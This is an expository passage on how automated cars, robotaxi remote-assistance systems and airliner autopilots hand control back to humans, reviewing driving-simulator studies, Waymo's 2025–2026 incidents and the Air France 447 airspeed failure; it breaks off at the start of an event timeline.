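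### How much each channel can carry

Speech can express any reason and lets drivers keep their eyes on the road, but they have to wait for the words. Text can express just as much and can be reread, but drivers have to look at it and can easily miss it. In one experiment that Kim and colleagues review, people playing a game on a tablet took 6.91 seconds to respond to a purely visual request and 2.24 seconds to respond to a sound. A reason given as text therefore needs another signal to draw the driver's attention to it.

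An icon is faster to take in than a sentence, but it works only for causes that drivers have already learned to recognise. The symbol of hands and a steering wheel that UN Regulation 157 requires is a command to take over and doesn't show the cause. A snowflake could show the cause, but it is hard to imagine an icon for "the cones stand in an unfamiliar pattern".

Lights and vibration can convey urgency and direction but little about the reason for a request. A vibration on the left of the seat might mean "hazard on the left" or "move left", and the driver has to know which. Huang and Pitts, in *Takeover requests for automated driving*, found that the side a signal came from had only a marginally significant effect on takeover time.

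A request can use one channel to attract attention and another to explain. In *The Effects of Multi-modal Takeover Request on Distracted Drivers' Takeover Performance*, 18 distracted drivers found the combination of a symbol and speech easiest to understand but hard to notice. Vibration with speech alerted them fastest.

Augmented reality can mark the cause of a request where it is, without words, or show the driver what to do about it. In an experiment by Lorenz that Kim and colleagues describe, some drivers saw a red area marking the danger and others saw a green path around it. A quarter of the drivers shown the red area braked to a stop without changing lanes, and none of those who did change lanes checked the lane beside them. The drivers shown the green path all followed similar paths around the obstacle instead of just stopping.

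### Whether to explain in the moment

One argument against explaining during a takeover is that it can delay the driver's response. Kim and colleagues report that adding text to a spoken request lengthened average takeover time from 3.24 to 4.61 seconds in one study, and adding an icon lengthened it from 4.32 to 4.88 seconds in another. At 120 km/h, a vehicle travels 46 metres in the extra 1.37 seconds from the first study. Both additions were visual, so some of the delay may come from looking at a screen instead of the road.

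Workload is a separate objection, since it would apply even if the message took no time to deliver. Taylor and colleagues cite research on time-critical tasks in which a system could give people its plan, reasoning and expected outcome. Giving all three raised trust, but people had better situation awareness and performed better when the system left out the reasoning. This resembles the 2024 result, where the outcome of the fault was more useful than its cause.

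Kim and colleagues point out that a slower start sometimes means a safer takeover, which is a fair defense of explanations when the driver has ten seconds to take over. This defense is much weaker when the car is already close to the hazard. In urgent cases, Kim and colleagues advise giving direct warnings or simple guidance instead of describing the surroundings.

A short cue can save more time than it takes by directing the driver's eyes to the right place. The main evidence comes from the younger drivers who heard about the risky road feature. An instruction can have a similar effect. In one of the reviewed studies, the message "Check for hazards" led drivers to check their mirrors without delaying the takeover.

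However, directing a driver's attention to one place can take it away from another. *Cost of Warning of Unseen Threats* (2015) addresses this concern with a closed-track study in which 22 people drove past objects on the way to a threat they could not yet see. A driver searching for the threat named in the warning might overlook something nearer. The car would therefore need to choose a cue for the most urgent hazard, which may not be what triggered the request, as in the low-sun example.

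A cue also has to be correct about the road. Half of Taylor and colleagues' participants had a robot that got one in three pieces of information wrong. They took 2.45 seconds on average to take over, compared with 1.54 seconds for those whose robot was always right, and they ignored more requests when they had to ask for reasons. The two groups had only 15 people each, but the 0.91-second difference is as large as the gain that Zhang, Peng and colleagues found from naming the accident. If both results are roughly right, a car that is often wrong about the cause would do better to give only the command.

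On present evidence, a sensible request would contain a command and at most two or three words about where to look or what the car can no longer do, which leaves no room to explain the trigger fully. Körber's delayed explanations and Matsuo's study of triggers and reasons avoid this problem because drivers have more time to take in the explanation.

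## Explanations given before and after the request

A takeover request can include only a few words of explanation. A car can give a longer one earlier, while the driver still has time, or after the driver has dealt with the hazard. An early explanation could help the driver prepare, but a late one can help only with future handovers, through what the driver learns from it.

### Advance notice

In *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (2021), Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues compared early warnings with explanations in a driving simulator. Twenty-three people aged 21 to 29 played a number puzzle on a tablet while the car drove through a city towards roadworks. Fifteen seconds before the roadworks, the car beeped, and the participants had to stop playing and take over. Another road user made the handover harder, for example by swerving between lanes. Each person drove once with each of four versions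 and then ranked them from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| Version | 30 s before the roadworks | 15 s before the roadworks | Average rank | Time pressure (20-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | Nothing | Beep | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Explanation | Nothing | Beep, then explanation | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Early warning | Warning that a request will come | Beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Early warning and explanation | Warning and explanation | Beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

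People's preferences depended mostly on the early warning. Thirteen people gave first place to the version with both an early warning and an explanation, and nobody gave it to the beep alone. But adding an explanation to the early warning did not significantly improve its rank, and it doubled the rating for time pressure. The ratings are only suggestive, because an overall test across all the questionnaire measures found no difference between the versions.

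The length of the explanations may be to blame. One, translated from German, has 35 words. It says that a red car has changed lanes three times in ten seconds and that its driver may be ill or drunk, then tells the listener to take over before the roadworks. At 2.5 words per second it would last 14 seconds, so even with the early start it would barely end before the beep. Eight people complained that the combined version took too long or gave too much information. One person who heard the explanation after the beep said, "I forgot because the explanation distracted me".

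Wiehr and colleagues reported what drivers liked but not their takeover times. Fewer than half of the planned 48 people had taken part when the pandemic closed the researchers' university. The researchers cite earlier work in which a sound well before the request led drivers to look at the road more and put their other task aside sooner.

A car can give 30 seconds' notice only of events it can predict that far ahead. Wiehr and colleagues used mock-ups in which the car could always do this, and they admit that no car could predict half a minute ahead that a nearby driver will run a red light. Such early notice is more feasible for roadworks marked on a map. It is unlikely to be feasible when a learned policy's uncertainty suddenly rises, because the networks trained on BMW's test drives predicted failures at most seven seconds ahead.

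### Requests in several stages

A multi-stage request gives the driver a series of increasingly insistent messages. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested three stages (information, warning and command) with 32 people in a simulator. The car was approaching its motorway exit, an event the system can predict from the start of the journey. The messages used speech, moving images or both.

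With the staged request, drivers looked at the road and took over sooner than with a single request, and they were better prepared. They also trusted the car more and reported a lower workload. The benefit was largest among women and among drivers who did not touch the controls until the final command. Those late responders had presumably used the earlier messages to get ready.

However, a staged request gives the driver both more notice and more information, so comparing it with a single request cannot show how much each contributes. The rankings in Wiehr's study suggest that the extra notice matters more, at least for drivers' comfort.

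Early messages can also fail. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* that very early warnings can lose their urgency or become easy to ignore. The first stage of their warning was a puff of peppermint, which a driver may miss. When the experimenter's cue to release the scent came three seconds before the request, drivers reported smelling it in only two of eight drives, compared with eight of 13 when the cue and the request coincided. Technical faults cut the experiment short, so these numbers are rough.

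### Showing how uncertain the car is

Another option is to display the car's uncertainty all the time, so that the driver can see a problem developing. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested the simplest version, a symbol that appears when the automation is uncertain. Drivers in a simulator did other tasks while the car drove. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer *time to collision*, the time before the car would hit something if nothing changed, than drivers without it. They also had better situation awareness and knew more about the automation's fallibility, yet they trusted it more.

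Kunze's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (2019), describes this symbol as a stylised uncertain face and compares it with two later displays. Helldin and colleagues (2013) used seven bars, one for each level of uncertainty. Drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers without them but still took over faster. The display used by Large and colleagues came closer to giving a reason because it showed the state of each sensor in green, amber or red. Their participants made a simulated 30-minute commute on five consecutive days, with an emergency takeover on the fourth. Those with the display were quicker to look at the road and put a hand on the wheel.

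Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency*, also measured the burden such a display puts on the driver. Thirty-four people did a visual search task on a tablet during a 20-minute motorway drive at 70 mph (113 km/h), while the fog changed between four levels. Half of them had a gauge in the form of a beating heart, which showed 50 beats a minute when visibility was a kilometre and 140 when it was about 90 metres. The drive ended with a stopped vehicle ahead, a car overtaking on the right and a takeover request that gave the driver seven seconds to respond.

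| | With the gauge | Without the gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Takeover time | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

The difference in takeover time was not significant, so the gauge improved people's driving after the request more clearly than their response time. Results were similar for the explanatory display in the 64-driver study.

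The gauge probably helped by warning drivers 40 seconds before the request, when the fog reached its thickest. Over those 40 seconds, drivers with the gauge cut their time on the search task by 22 percentage points. Drivers without it hardly changed their behaviour, although they could see the same fog through the windscreen. Their trust in the car also stayed the same as the fog changed, while drivers with the gauge trusted the car less as visibility dropped.

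But drivers had to keep looking at the gauge for it to work. They spent about 12% of their time on it before the request, reported more effort and disliked having to check it constantly. They also completed fewer searches than the other group, even when the gauge was at its lowest. This is a serious drawback at level 3, where the car is supposed to free the driver to do something else. In Helldin's study, by contrast, drivers could look away for longer, so the drawback may depend on the design. Kunze's thesis then tests a display that drivers can notice without looking straight at it. This display reduced glances and effort and kept the safety benefits.

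If the car requests a takeover when its uncertainty score crosses a threshold, a gauge of that score is faithful in a narrow sense, because it shows the score approaching the threshold. But the gauge doesn't show why the system is uncertain. Splitting the display by driving function would give a better clue, though according to the thesis, the extra detail can increase the driver's workload.

The simulated gauge was also accurate because the experimenters tied its heartbeat directly to visibility. A real gauge would be only as accurate as the score it was based on. If the model stayed overconfident in glare from a low sun, the gauge would show a calm heartbeat, and a driver who had learned to rely on it might be worse off than one who had never had it.

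### Explaining after the takeover

Once the driver has dealt with the hazard, a long explanation can no longer distract them from it. Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018) tested this with 40 people in a simulator, half of whom received an explanation after each takeover request. Each participant experienced three takeovers, with causes ranging from obvious to obscure.

Drivers who received explanations felt more strongly that they understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers, but they did not trust or accept the system more. Their trust fell after a takeover caused by roadworks, while the other group's trust stayed the same throughout. Perhaps the explanation drew attention to a weakness that drivers would otherwise have overlooked, in which case the lower trust may have been justified.

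The drivers studied by Körber's team reported understanding the system, but Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* that the team never checked whether this understanding was correct. In the low-sun example, a driver wrongly told "Roadworks ahead" would also report understanding the handover.

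The delay between the request and the explanation also matters. Körber's explanation came 14 seconds after the request, but Wiehr and colleagues cite research in which drivers needed around 40 seconds to regain stable control. Matsuo and colleagues waited about 35 seconds for the driver to switch the automation back on, then another five seconds before giving the explanation.

### Learning the car's limits from reasons

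Matsuo and colleagues tested whether explanations teach drivers the car's true limits, and whether drivers act on what they have learned. A simulated level 3 car drove at 80 km/h on a two-lane highway. It could not handle curves with a radius below 230 metres or fog that cut visibility below 40 metres, and it requested a takeover ten seconds before reaching either limit. The experimenters randomly assigned 45 people to three groups of 15:

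- The command group heard only "Take over!", spoken twice.
- The cue group heard "Thick fog, take over!" or "Sharp curve, take over!", also twice.
- The reason group heard the same cue and, after switching the automation back on, a ten-second explanation that included the limit. For fog, it was that the car has difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles when it is impossible to see more than 40 metres ahead.

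Every driver first read a manual that listed both limits among several others. They then went through 13 situations in a fixed order. The first nine combined fog with a curve, so that drivers could easily blame the wrong one. In thin fog, for example, the car requested a takeover on a sharp curve because of the curve alone, but kept driving on a gentle one. Eight of the 13 situations led to a request, so the reason group heard eight explanations.

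In the fourteenth situation, the car approached a curve with a radius of 150 metres in clear weather. Its automation reached its limit and switched off without a takeover request or any other warning. A driver who did nothing would hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later. Afterwards, every participant took a test on whether the car could drive itself in each of the 13 earlier situations.

| | Command group | Cue group | Reason group |
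|---|---|---|---|
| Median test score out of 13 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Took over before the automation switched off | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Took over later but did not crash | 4 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Crashed | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The third row assumes that nobody who took over early went on to crash.

The result matters because a car can't be relied on to request every takeover it needs. A sensor may fail, or a learned policy may choose the wrong action with high confidence. Even a well-worded takeover message can't help if the car never sends it. A driver who knows the true limit can still act, and most of the reason group did, although the car gave them no more warning than it gave the others.

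Drivers in the cue group learned which condition had triggered each request and scored nearly as well on the test, but only one more driver took over early in this group than in the command group. The cue "sharp curve" gave the trigger but not the threshold, so drivers who had also passed through gentler curves without a request had to work out for themselves how sharp a curve had to be to trigger one.

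The command group's results show that a manual achieves little by itself. The right answer was "no" for eight of the 13 situations, so a person who always answered "no" would have scored 8, just below the group's median. Matsuo and colleagues cite two other studies in which training before the first drive helped at first, but drivers forgot much of it after a few takeovers. Repeating the car's limits after each request would keep reminding drivers of them, and it did not raise the workload that drivers reported.

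With 15 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. If the messages made no difference, differences in crashes at least this large would occur 4.4% of the time. But the cue and reason groups did not differ significantly in average takeover time (p = 0.07), and the difference between six crashes and one would not be significant either if compared alone. The evidence that a cue and a reason together work better than a bare command is stronger than the evidence for the reason by itself. Across all 45 people, those with higher test scores tended to take over earlier, but the correlation was modest (0.35).

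The final test was also easier than a real failure would be. It used a curve with the same radius, in the same clear weather, as one for which the car had requested a takeover four situations earlier. Road signs showed how sharp each curve was, so drivers who remembered the limit could compare it with the sign, but there is no such sign for fog. The test also came at the end of the same session, so it doesn't show how much the drivers would have remembered a month later.

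All the participants were in their twenties. The most important limitation is probably that they had no other task and were free to watch the road. Knowing that the car cannot handle sharp curves does not help a driver who is watching a film and never sees the curve. At level 3, this knowledge might lead people to look up more often on winding roads, but nobody has shown that it does. At level 2, where drivers should be watching the road anyway, the benefit may carry over more directly.

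### If the stated reason were wrong

Matsuo and colleagues gave only true reasons, because the same two rules decided when to request a takeover and which explanation to play. If a learned policy decided when to request a takeover, the explanation could differ from what actually triggered the request.

Suppose the explanation after each sharp curve in thin fog had blamed the fog. Drivers would have found this plausible because they had seen the fog. After several such drives, a conscientious driver would have learned to watch for fog and would have had no reason to worry about a sharp curve in clear weather. In the final test, the car failed on a sharp curve in clear weather. The driver would have had 1.5 seconds to take over, but the average takeover takes 2.72 seconds.

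A wrong number could be just as harmful, depending on the direction of the error. If the car can handle fog down to 40 metres of visibility but the explanation gives 60, drivers will sometimes take over unnecessarily. If the explanation gives 20, they will leave the car in control in fog it cannot handle. The better the explanation teaches drivers, the more closely they will follow the wrong number.

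In the earlier experiment with an unreliable talking robot, drivers whose robot was often wrong took longer to respond. This is a partial answer because those drivers could see some of the mistakes for themselves. A false reason for a handover is harder to catch if the scene contains something that fits it. Researchers could test this by repeating Matsuo's experiment with a fourth group that receives plausible but false reasons, and counting how many drivers in that group crash on the last curve.

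A learned policy may not have a limit that can be stated in one sentence. Its uncertainty might cross the threshold at 60 metres of visibility on a worn road surface and at 35 metres on a freshly painted one. "Less than 40 metres" would then be a rough summary of its behaviour. Such a summary could still be useful to drivers if it errs on the side of caution.

### When the car takes control from the driver

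Explanations can also follow a transfer of control from the human to the system. Future cars may block a driver's input or take control entirely, for example in immediate danger. In *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving*, Dixon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) had 46 people experience such interventions in two simulated scenarios, followed by one of three text messages. Some messages included the reason for the car's behaviour ("why" information), and others described who now had control over what ("how" information).

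The "why" information led to better understanding, more trust and more appropriate reliance on the automation. In Körber's study, by contrast, reasons did not raise trust. In the braking study by Koo and colleagues, "why" messages also worked better than "how" messages, though "how" in that study meant an action such as braking. Dixon and colleagues found that the texts had only a minor influence on how people judged the intervention, and that the driving scenario mattered much more.

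A driver whose car has just taken control was already driving, so probably had some awareness of the road, and does not need to act at once. The driver wants to know whether the car was right to intervene and has time to read an explanation. Consistent with this, people looked at the display more often when the car had taken control than when it had only blocked their input. A driver who has just been handed control, however, needs to find the hazard first. Dixon's results therefore support explaining an intervention afterwards, but they are weak evidence for putting the same text in a takeover request.

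## Requests to a remote operator

When a driverless taxi's software cannot decide how to proceed, it sends a request over a data link to a person in an office. The taxi stops or keeps driving cautiously while it waits, so that person doesn't have to take over the driving within seconds. The request is usually a specific question.

### Assistance and remote driving

In *remote assistance*, the person answers the question or proposes a path, and the car's software still does all the steering and braking. In *remote driving*, the person steers and brakes over the link. Nearly every American robotaxi company describes its service as remote assistance.

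Waymo runs the largest such service. Its agents respond when a car sends a request rather than watching the cars continuously, and the car can use or reject their advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). *Waymo san francisco power outage*, techyes' copy of an article from The Verge, says the agent gets live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect. aggregoctt's *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* quotes a letter in which Waymo told the US Senate that the tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

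Suppose a driverless taxi detects cones across part of its lane. It stops and sends a remote operator the camera views with the question "Is this lane closed?" The operator answers "yes" and draws a path through the next lane. The taxi's software checks the path against its sensor data, then follows or rejects it.

Some companies keep a form of remote driving as a backup. Tesla's staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which collects seven companies' answers to the senator's questions in early 2026. Waymo's US staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but they have done so only in training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

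The companies also gave the senator figures for the delay on the link. A dash means that his office's report has no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
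| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

The delay matters far more for remote driving than for remote assistance. With a delay of 300 ms in each direction, a remote driver sees the road as it was 0.3 seconds ago, and each command takes another 0.3 seconds to reach the car. At 10 mph, the car travels 2.7 metres in those 0.6 seconds, not counting the driver's reaction time. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable limit for assistance. If the car has stopped, half a second of delay is trivial compared with the time the agent spends looking at the scene.

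Traffic keeps moving around a stopped car, so an answer such as "the lane is clear" can be out of date by the time it arrives. Zoox and Waymo both told the senator that their cars can disregard bad advice. Several companies also said that a car that loses contact performs what amounts to a minimal risk manoeuvre, typically pulling over.

### The question as a reason

A driver who gets a takeover request may see only a picture of hands and a steering wheel. A remote agent learns more from the request, because answering a question such as "Is this lane closed?" requires knowing that the lane is the problem. According to Futurism, agents also decide whether a car should abandon an obstructed lane and how it should handle unexpected roadworks.

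The car's response to the answer also shows whether the question reflected a real reason for stopping. If the car drives on after "no" and changes lanes after "yes", the status of the lane was at least part of the reason. If it stays put after either answer, something else was stopping it. A driver who takes over from a level 3 car gets no such evidence, because the car stops making its own decisions at the handover.

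The question "Is this lane closed?" leaves out why the software could not answer it. The cause could be low sun on the camera or an unfamiliar pattern of cones, and the operator might want to know which. A person, whether remote or in the car, can probably help more with strange cones than with glare.

A narrow question can also make the operator overlook the rest of the scene. An operator asked about a lane will study the lane and may miss a person stepping out from between parked vehicles, so the car's sensors have to cover everything else.

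The agent cannot feel the car's movement, which might reveal ice or a flat tyre, and sees only what the cameras cover. Waymo's agents do not monitor cars between requests, so they also miss what happened in the minutes before a request. Recorded views show some of this but take time to watch. The plant operators Bainbridge described arrived a quarter of an hour early to build up the same kind of knowledge.

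Waymo told the Senate that these exchanges "typically last only seconds", according to techyes' *Waymo remote assistance senate letter robotaxi philippines*. This is the company's own description, and it does not show how well the agent understood the scene. Drivers in the earlier work on hazard alerts needed at least eight seconds to regain adequate situation awareness, even though they were already sitting in the car. Answering a yes-or-no question about one lane should take less time, but an agent who answers in three seconds may have checked only what the question asked about.

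Cars sometimes act on wrong answers from remote operators. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey uses the case to question the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The doubt seems justified, because a car can reject a path that runs into an obstacle its sensors detect, but it has little basis for detecting a wrong answer to a question it could not resolve itself.

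### How many cars each person serves

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Half the agents work in the Philippines, where they must hold a local driving licence but not an American one. All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their cars need help.

Waymo's other figures put an upper limit on the rate of requests, though it is too loose to settle how autonomous the cars are. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of work a week. The cars give about 400,000 rides and cover four million miles in that time, so agents can spend an average of at most 106 seconds per ride, or 11 seconds per mile. If each request took ten seconds, they could handle about one per mile. The true rate must be lower, because the 70 include the team that deals with crashes, and agents cannot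 be busy every second.

Many of the requests may not have needed a person. According to particlenews, the software resolves most of them before anyone responds, but this is weak evidence because the source is a machine-written summary of Waymo's letter. If the summary is right, the cars send requests early, while they are still working on the problem. This is sensible when agents are available, since an unnecessary request wastes a few seconds of one agent's time and doesn't disturb a passenger.

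### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped in the streets. Waymo's software was already designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent a remote agent a "confirmation check" before crossing, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the checks came in what the company calls a "concentrated spike". The resulting backlog delayed some answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

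Waymo's account includes neither the number of requests nor the length of the waits. An invented example shows how quickly a backlog can grow. If 70 agents each spend half a minute on a request, then

capacity = 70 ÷ 0.5 = 140 requests per minute

The agents can keep up with 130 requests per minute, but at 200 the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait more than four minutes, probably at a junction.

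Staffing of this kind works as long as cars run into trouble at different times. One car's blocked lane is unrelated to another's, so the requests spread out over the day. A power cut causes hundreds of cars to send requests for the same reason within minutes. The threshold for sending one had also stayed the same while the fleet grew. Waymo says it introduced the checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

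Since the requests from all these cars were about the same thing, one answer could in principle have served most of them. Waymo's remedy takes roughly this approach, with a software update that gives every car information about regional power cuts so that it can cross dark junctions "more decisively". An agent who sees one car's request about one dark signal cannot answer for the whole fleet, but a system that compares the reasons behind many requests could recognise the common cause and send the answer to every car.

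Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That is mostly fair, although the cars created the load by sending requests about a situation they could handle. The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have been unable to reach an agent, though Waymo's account mentions only the backlog.

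Answering the cars' requests one at a time may not have cleared the streets either. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone would have had to work out which to move first.

Whether stopping is the safe choice for a car that is unsure depends on how many others stop too. At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters were blocked at two fires. Waymo said at a city hearing that the surge had also delayed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews.

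California's 2026 rules require companies to be able to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The 30-second limit does not apply to requests from the cars.

### Cars that did not recognise their limit

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in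 its other markets too (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the three cars sent a request for help. Neither the DMV statement quoted by KQED nor Potter's longer account in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions one.

The causes of similar incidents in the spring are better documented. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's description of the defect, gives two possible causes for the May incidents. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

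Either cause could prevent a request. A car that has not recognised a construction zone would not request help with it. A general uncertainty score might still rise, but not if the model is confidently wrong, like the one in the earlier tests whose confidence hardly changed in glare. In the other case, the software may have detected the cones and still rated the path between them as the best available, so it would have had a plan and no apparent need for advice.

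This failure is hard to catch because remote agents who wait for requests will not notice a car that drives into a closed lane without sending one. The people who do notice may be unable to act. A passenger whose taxi entered a construction zone on Highway 101 in May told ABC7 Los Angeles that "it went through the cones and then sped up straight away" (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026).

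On 6 November, highway patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while a crew cleared debris. A Waymo car edged towards a gap beside them and hesitated, then went back to its lane after the officers closed the gap (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*). The hesitation suggests that the software may have detected a problem, which would make this a better moment for a request to a remote operator than the drive through the cones.

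Lowering the threshold at which cars ask for help would work only where the score rises at least a little, and it would bring back the volume of requests that overwhelmed the agents in December. The recall report does not connect the freeway incidents with Waymo's effort to make its cars more decisive at dark signals, but the first problem calls for a lower threshold and the second for a higher one. A better threshold cannot solve both unless the software also gets better at telling a closed lane from a dark traffic light it can handle.

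Waymo's summer remedy focused mostly on recognizing construction zones. The new software was meant to identify them better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also arranged for "more Remote Assistance capability" once a car had entered a zone, which helps only if the car has detected the zone or someone else has noticed it. Every driverless car had the software by 29 June, and the three cars entered the closure on Route 101 four months later.

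According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Waymo issued another recall on 20 November over closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

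## How aircraft hand control back to pilots

A level 3 car alerts its driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. An airliner's autopilot often gives no advance warning, and its alarm means it has already disconnected. In cruise, the pilots may have minutes to respond where a driver has seconds, because an aircraft in level flight stays roughly level for a while if nobody disturbs it. But a driver can look through the windscreen for the cause, while pilots in cloud have to find it on their instruments, which may themselves be the cause.

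### What makes an autopilot disconnect

Pilots can disconnect the autopilot themselves. The US rule for large airliners, eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, requires a quick-disconnect control on both control wheels. Some autopilots also disconnect when a pilot pushes hard enough against the controls. The US aviation regulator's guidance on this rule, FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), covers designs with and without this feature. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot in either of these ways usually already intends to fly.

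Other causes can surprise the pilots. One of the autopilot's computers may fail, or the sensors may disagree. The aircraft may also bank too steeply or approach a *stall*, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigators' account of the loss of Air France flight 447, explains what an Airbus A330 does when its airspeed readings disagree. Three independent systems measure airspeed. Each compares the pressure inside a *Pitot probe*, a heated tube that faces the airflow, with the pressure of the surrounding air. The autopilot's computer checks each reading against the other two and rejects any that deviates too far. The autopilot needs at least two valid sources, so it disconnects after a second rejection.

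The flight control computers, which turn the pilots' stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, run their own checks. They normally use the middle one of the three speeds. If one reading strays, they reject it and average the other two, and if those two then differ too much, they reject both. They also react if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second. For a real aircraft, that would mean

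deceleration = 30 knots ÷ 1 s = 15.4 m/s², or about 1.6 g

An airliner in cruise cannot slow down that fast, so a drop of this size almost certainly comes from the sensors.

Comparing speed readings can't confirm that they are right, because wrong readings can agree. BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or the closely related A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. In seven of them the crew switched an autopilot back on during the event, and in two of those seven, two speed readings agreed but were wrong. In December 2010 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told crews not to reconnect the autopilot until the speed readings had been plausible for 30 seconds. The neural networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer.

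An autopilot can also stay engaged when it should disconnect. In 1996, a Boeing 757 operated by Birgenair took off with a blocked probe on the captain's side. The airspeed on the captain's display rose to 350 knots, and in response the autopilot raised the nose while the autothrottle reduced thrust. The crew disconnected the autopilot only after noticing that the aircraft was losing speed and height, and the aircraft crashed into the sea soon afterwards.

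### What the pilots hear and see

The US rule requires a visual and an audible warning to each pilot when the autopilot disengages, and the warning must be distinct from all others in the cockpit. It also limits how far the aircraft may lurch at that moment. Like the UN rules for level 3 cars, it does not require the warning to include a reason.

On the A330, one loss of airspeed data can switch off several functions within seconds. Each has its own signals.

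| What stops working | What the pilots get |
|---|---|
| Autopilot | A "cavalry charge" sound, a red warning light and the message "AUTO FLT AP OFF" |
| Autothrust, which controls engine power | The message "AUTO FLT A/THR OFF", then "ENG THRUST LOCKED" with a chime every five seconds |
| Flight director, which displays steering guidance | Two green crossbars vanish and a red flag appears |
| Some of the protections against flying too slowly or too steeply | The message "PROT LOST" and a maximum speed |

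All of these signals indicate consequences rather than their causes. For the most urgent dangers, such as windshear or approaching terrain, U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) also calls for a dedicated voice or tone and a dedicated visual alert in each pilot's main field of view, so that the crew understands the danger without consulting other displays. The cavalry charge meets part of that standard because it identifies the event unmistakably, but the pilots must look elsewhere for the cause.

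The safety case for such a handover depends on what the pilots do next. According to BEA, designers expect them to control the aircraft first, then identify the fault and apply the right procedure. If the danger is immediate, pilots should perform the first steps from memory. They are expected to react to a stall warning within seconds, even though an airline pilot may meet a real one only a few times in a career.

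According to BEA, this works only if the signs are credible and noticeable enough to draw the crew's attention away from other concerns. The crew must be able to identify the problem very quickly and have practised the memory steps until they are reflexes. Nothing in the cockpit should suggest a different action. Most of these conditions were not met on Air France 447.

### Air France 447

The A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Shortly after 2 a.m. Universal Time, it was flying through cloud over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet (about 10,700 metres). The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit, one flying and the other monitoring.

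Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes faster than the heaters could clear them. In BEA's example, an A330 is cruising at 272 knots when ice lowers its measured Mach number from 0.8 to 0.3. The displayed speed falls to 97 knots and the displayed altitude falls by about 300 feet, although the aircraft has neither slowed nor descended.

| Time | Since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
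| 2:10:05 | 0 s | The autopilot disconnects and the pilot flying takes the controls |
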